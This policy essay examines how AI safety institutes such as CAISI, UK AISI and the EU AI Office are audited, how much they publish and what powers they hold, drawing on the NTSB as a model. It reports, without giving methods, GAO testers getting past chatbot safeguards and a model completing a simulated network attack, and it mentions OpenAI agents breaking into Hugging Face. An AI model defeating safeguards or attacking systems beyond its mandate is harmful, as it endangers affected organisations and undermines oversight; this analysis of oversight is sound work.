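To tell a body like A from a body like B, an auditor needs the version of each model that the developer first submitted, the faults the evaluators found, and a list of changes made before approval. A more direct check is for the auditor to secretly submit ten models with known flaws. A should catch about eight and B about one, and B's chance of catching eight or more is less than one in a million. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, though, so outsiders should also re-test a random sample of approved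 models, and the auditor should check how many of them later caused serious incidents.

CAISI and AISI don't formally approve models, but the test still works for them if a report without serious concerns counts as an approval. A developer's sales staff will probably treat such a report as one.

### CAISI's publications

Outsiders can judge a body this way only if it publishes enough. In late 2024 CAISI, then under its original name, and AISI jointly published pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After CAISI was renamed in 2025, its best-known evaluations were of Chinese models. That September it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that their censorship might pose risks. It later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

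On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary early-access scheme. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," according to the Federal Register, but the order has no provision for telling the public. It also doesn't mention CAISI, though the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

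A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test models internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI had defended CAISI in talks with the administration. It may have done so out of respect for CAISI's testers, but analysts also thought companies might fear that security officials would slow their releases.

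The order did not require the halt. It deals with cyber abilities, so it gave no reason to hold back findings on other subjects, such as biological weapons.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible."

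CAISI did publish again that summer. Its 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8 but cites a company valuation from July 17. On July 23 it released a joint study with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October Scale AI published a chemistry test developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later CAISI released draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22.

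The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported in November, in the article ABC News carried, that the center had stopped publishing its research. But these four publications concern Chinese models or testing methods, and none reports on a new American model, as two did in 2024. American models appear in the summer reports only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names three of them and gives their scores, while the Kimi K3 study refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models."

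Findings on censorship have disappeared too. Representative Ro Khanna complained in August, in the letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, it was supposed to study the subject and publish "as appropriate." The GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda. National security is a weak explanation for the omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats party slogans doesn't help a hacker.

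The public can't easily check the rules of the new system either. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

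### Security and outside scrutiny

Regulators have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer blocks it. A detailed ranking of models' hacking skills could help a foreign intelligence service decide which one to steal first.

A public body can publish its findings and leave out the details, which carry most of the danger. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the congressional auditor, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards on each within 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO published the result in November but withheld the prompts and methods, and did not identify individual platforms in the detailed findings, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

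Publication also let the companies respond. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had run too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare platforms, and GAO agreed. If the report had stayed secret, an official might have used it to favour one company over another without anyone pointing out that it had too few trials to support the comparison.

Anonymous results are less useful to customers, however. CAICT, a state-linked Chinese institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, but it anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A bank choosing between those models would not learn which ones to worry about.

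CAISI's summer reports are the best argument for naming models. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that the model could not have seen in training, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also disclosed that its scores on another programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its set-up differs. This disclosure lets readers allow for the difference, which an official who received only the score could not do.

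The Kimi K3 study was also useful to defenders. It came out four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. UK AISI and CAISI warned that Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. They explained that the network had no active defenders. Companies with weak security could act on the warning, which gave attackers little they couldn't have learned by trying the model themselves.

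Secrecy carries a security risk too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems may make those systems a target.

On the day a developer releases a model, the body should publish the model's name and version, the length and conditions of the testing, the main conclusion and the evaluators' confidence in it. It could withhold unfixed flaws for 90 days, a common limit among people who report software vulnerabilities, and keep test questions private while it is still using them. An official who wants to withhold more should have to give written reasons and set a date for reconsidering. The June halt was tied to implementing an order whose last fixed deadlines fell on August 1, but reporters were still describing the halt in November.

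### Lessons from an accident investigator

A body can change how companies behave without the power to order them to. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It publishes the probable cause of each and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline.

Congress set up the board in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress cut those ties in the 1970s because the board often has to criticise the department, whose agencies include the FAA. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department. In this public reply, the secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal.

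The US National Transportation Safety Board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure has the same weakness as a refusal rate, since the board could raise it by asking for less. Individual cases are more informative. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations on March 11 about a helicopter route close to the runways, and the government accepted them within days. But the board spent decades asking for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways took until 2020 to finish installing them.

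This model would suit an AI safety institute investigating an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in several countries wanted to know how it had happened, and most of the evidence was in the company's logs. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, but CAISI and AISI can't. A government that copied the model would need to give its institute this power, even while denying it other powers over companies.

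The board also has manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they take no part in its analysis. Courts may not use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, though they can use factual reports by its investigators. A similar rule might help AISI. As oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a developer that learns of a new danger from AISI may become liable for negligence if it does nothing, so it has a reason not to let AISI look for dangers.

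The comparison with accident investigators works less well before a model is released. They can take a year or more because the wreckage doesn't change, while a developer may be planning to launch next week. An AI institute would need an answer before the launch, or within two weeks if the model is already on sale.

The board's recommendations also matter because many of them go to the FAA, which can ground aircraft. CAISI has no comparable regulator to send recommendations to, and neither will AISI unless Parliament creates something like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed. oliritchie would keep that regulator separate from AISI and strictly limit what the two share, so that developers don't stop talking to AISI. Those limits make sense for raw files and candid conversations, but AISI should send its conclusions to the regulator automatically. Otherwise the regulator would have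 to rediscover every danger AISI had already found.

### What can follow a bad finding

| | What can follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Advice to the developer, a warning to ministers, publication | Developers and ministers may ignore it |
| CAISI | Feedback to the developer, briefings for officials | Nobody has a legal duty to listen |
| AI Office | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, and fines | Political pressure from Washington |
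| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | NSA recommendations that developers must generally follow | The developer may go ahead if the review is late |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court order blocking the model | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Dario Amodei's November plan | A government block on risky training | It needs a law and a large staff to enforce it |

AISI has more influence than its lack of powers would suggest. Transformer reported in July that the institute's findings feed into regulators' work and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. CAISI had less influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's June order took it offline, and its director reportedly briefed officials, but the evaluations appear to have had little effect on the outcome, which according to Transformer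 depended on a struggle among people close to the president. An adviser can lose influence when the prime minister changes, so a right to submit written findings to whoever makes the decision would be more durable.

Europe's AI Office can force a developer to act. Its largest fine for a big company, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by launching a month early might risk the fine, so the office's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the stronger threat.

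Using either power will provoke a political backlash. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price," according to Soares. Researchers and campaigners had nonetheless urged the Commission to use its AI powers with confidence. One of them, Chloé Touzet, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Confident early action would help the Office's credibility, but losing its first case in court would damage it, so the Office should start with a clear breach, such as a refusal to answer questions.

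American proposals differ mostly in who bears the burden of proof. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress became public on October 16. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

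The advantage of a court test is that a judge would have asked the Commerce Department for evidence before it took Anthropic's models offline in June, and both sides would have had to explain themselves. But requiring a danger to be "imminent" could keep a court from acting in time. If evaluators found that a model raised a beginner's chance of growing a dangerous virus from 1% to 10%, but couldn't name anyone who was about to try, a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. By the time the government could identify an attacker, the developer might have published the model's weights, and a court couldn't reverse that.

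Congress could keep court review but let the agency act first. It might allow the agency to halt a release for 14 days if the agency had reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, and require a court's approval to extend the halt. The government would still have to justify a long delay, but a developer couldn't avoid a halt simply by launching before a court ruled. A wrongly halted developer would lose two weeks of sales, so Congress might also provide compensation.

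Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November that goes further than the leaked draft in one respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

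Acting during training matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the unreleased OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to finish. If an evaluation takes six weeks, as in the earlier example, a 60-day wait leaves officials 18 days to read the report and respond.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard that doesn't prove capture. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models. Finding the evaluators would be harder. Placing four in each of eight companies would take 32 people, nearly as many as the AI Office's whole safety unit, and working beside the same engineers every day would strain their independence.

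### Answering to a legislature

An institute that can't give orders has to report its findings to somebody who can. Legislators are the natural audience, because they can change the law and don't owe their jobs to the minister, who might want the findings kept quiet.

AISI has been slow to meet the Business and Trade Committee. On September 7, Liam Byrne complained that the institute had not confirmed the committee's request for a meeting. The committee needed AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Byrne demanded a response by September 15 and sent a copy to the AI minister. The delay may only reflect poor diary-keeping in a busy summer, but a committee that waits two months for a meeting can't examine a model before its developer replaces it.

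A meeting has limits, too, because under the British government's guidance for officials, civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers. AISI's director can therefore explain a test result, but can't easily tell MPs that a minister has ignored it. Parliament has solved this problem for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, by making its head an officer of the House of Commons rather than a civil servant. Parliament could leave AISI in its department and give its director the right to report findings directly to a committee.

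In his letter, Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He was the senior Democrat on a Republican-led committee, so he could not issue a subpoena. That will change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk.

Hassan had also requested the GAO tests. GAO works for Congress, so no cabinet secretary could stop it from publishing. Its investigators ran only a few trials, on models already on sale to the public, and they can't replace CAISI. But they gave Congress findings about four American companies' products in a year when the executive branch was keeping its own assessments quiet. Other legislatures could fund a small testing team of their own, or at least commission tests from universities.

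Some findings will be too sensitive for an open hearing. Britain already has a committee of parliamentarians that examines secret intelligence work, but its reports can be delayed. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election. A law on AI findings should therefore set a deadline for the government to publish a version without the secret parts, and let the committee publish its own if the government misses the deadline.
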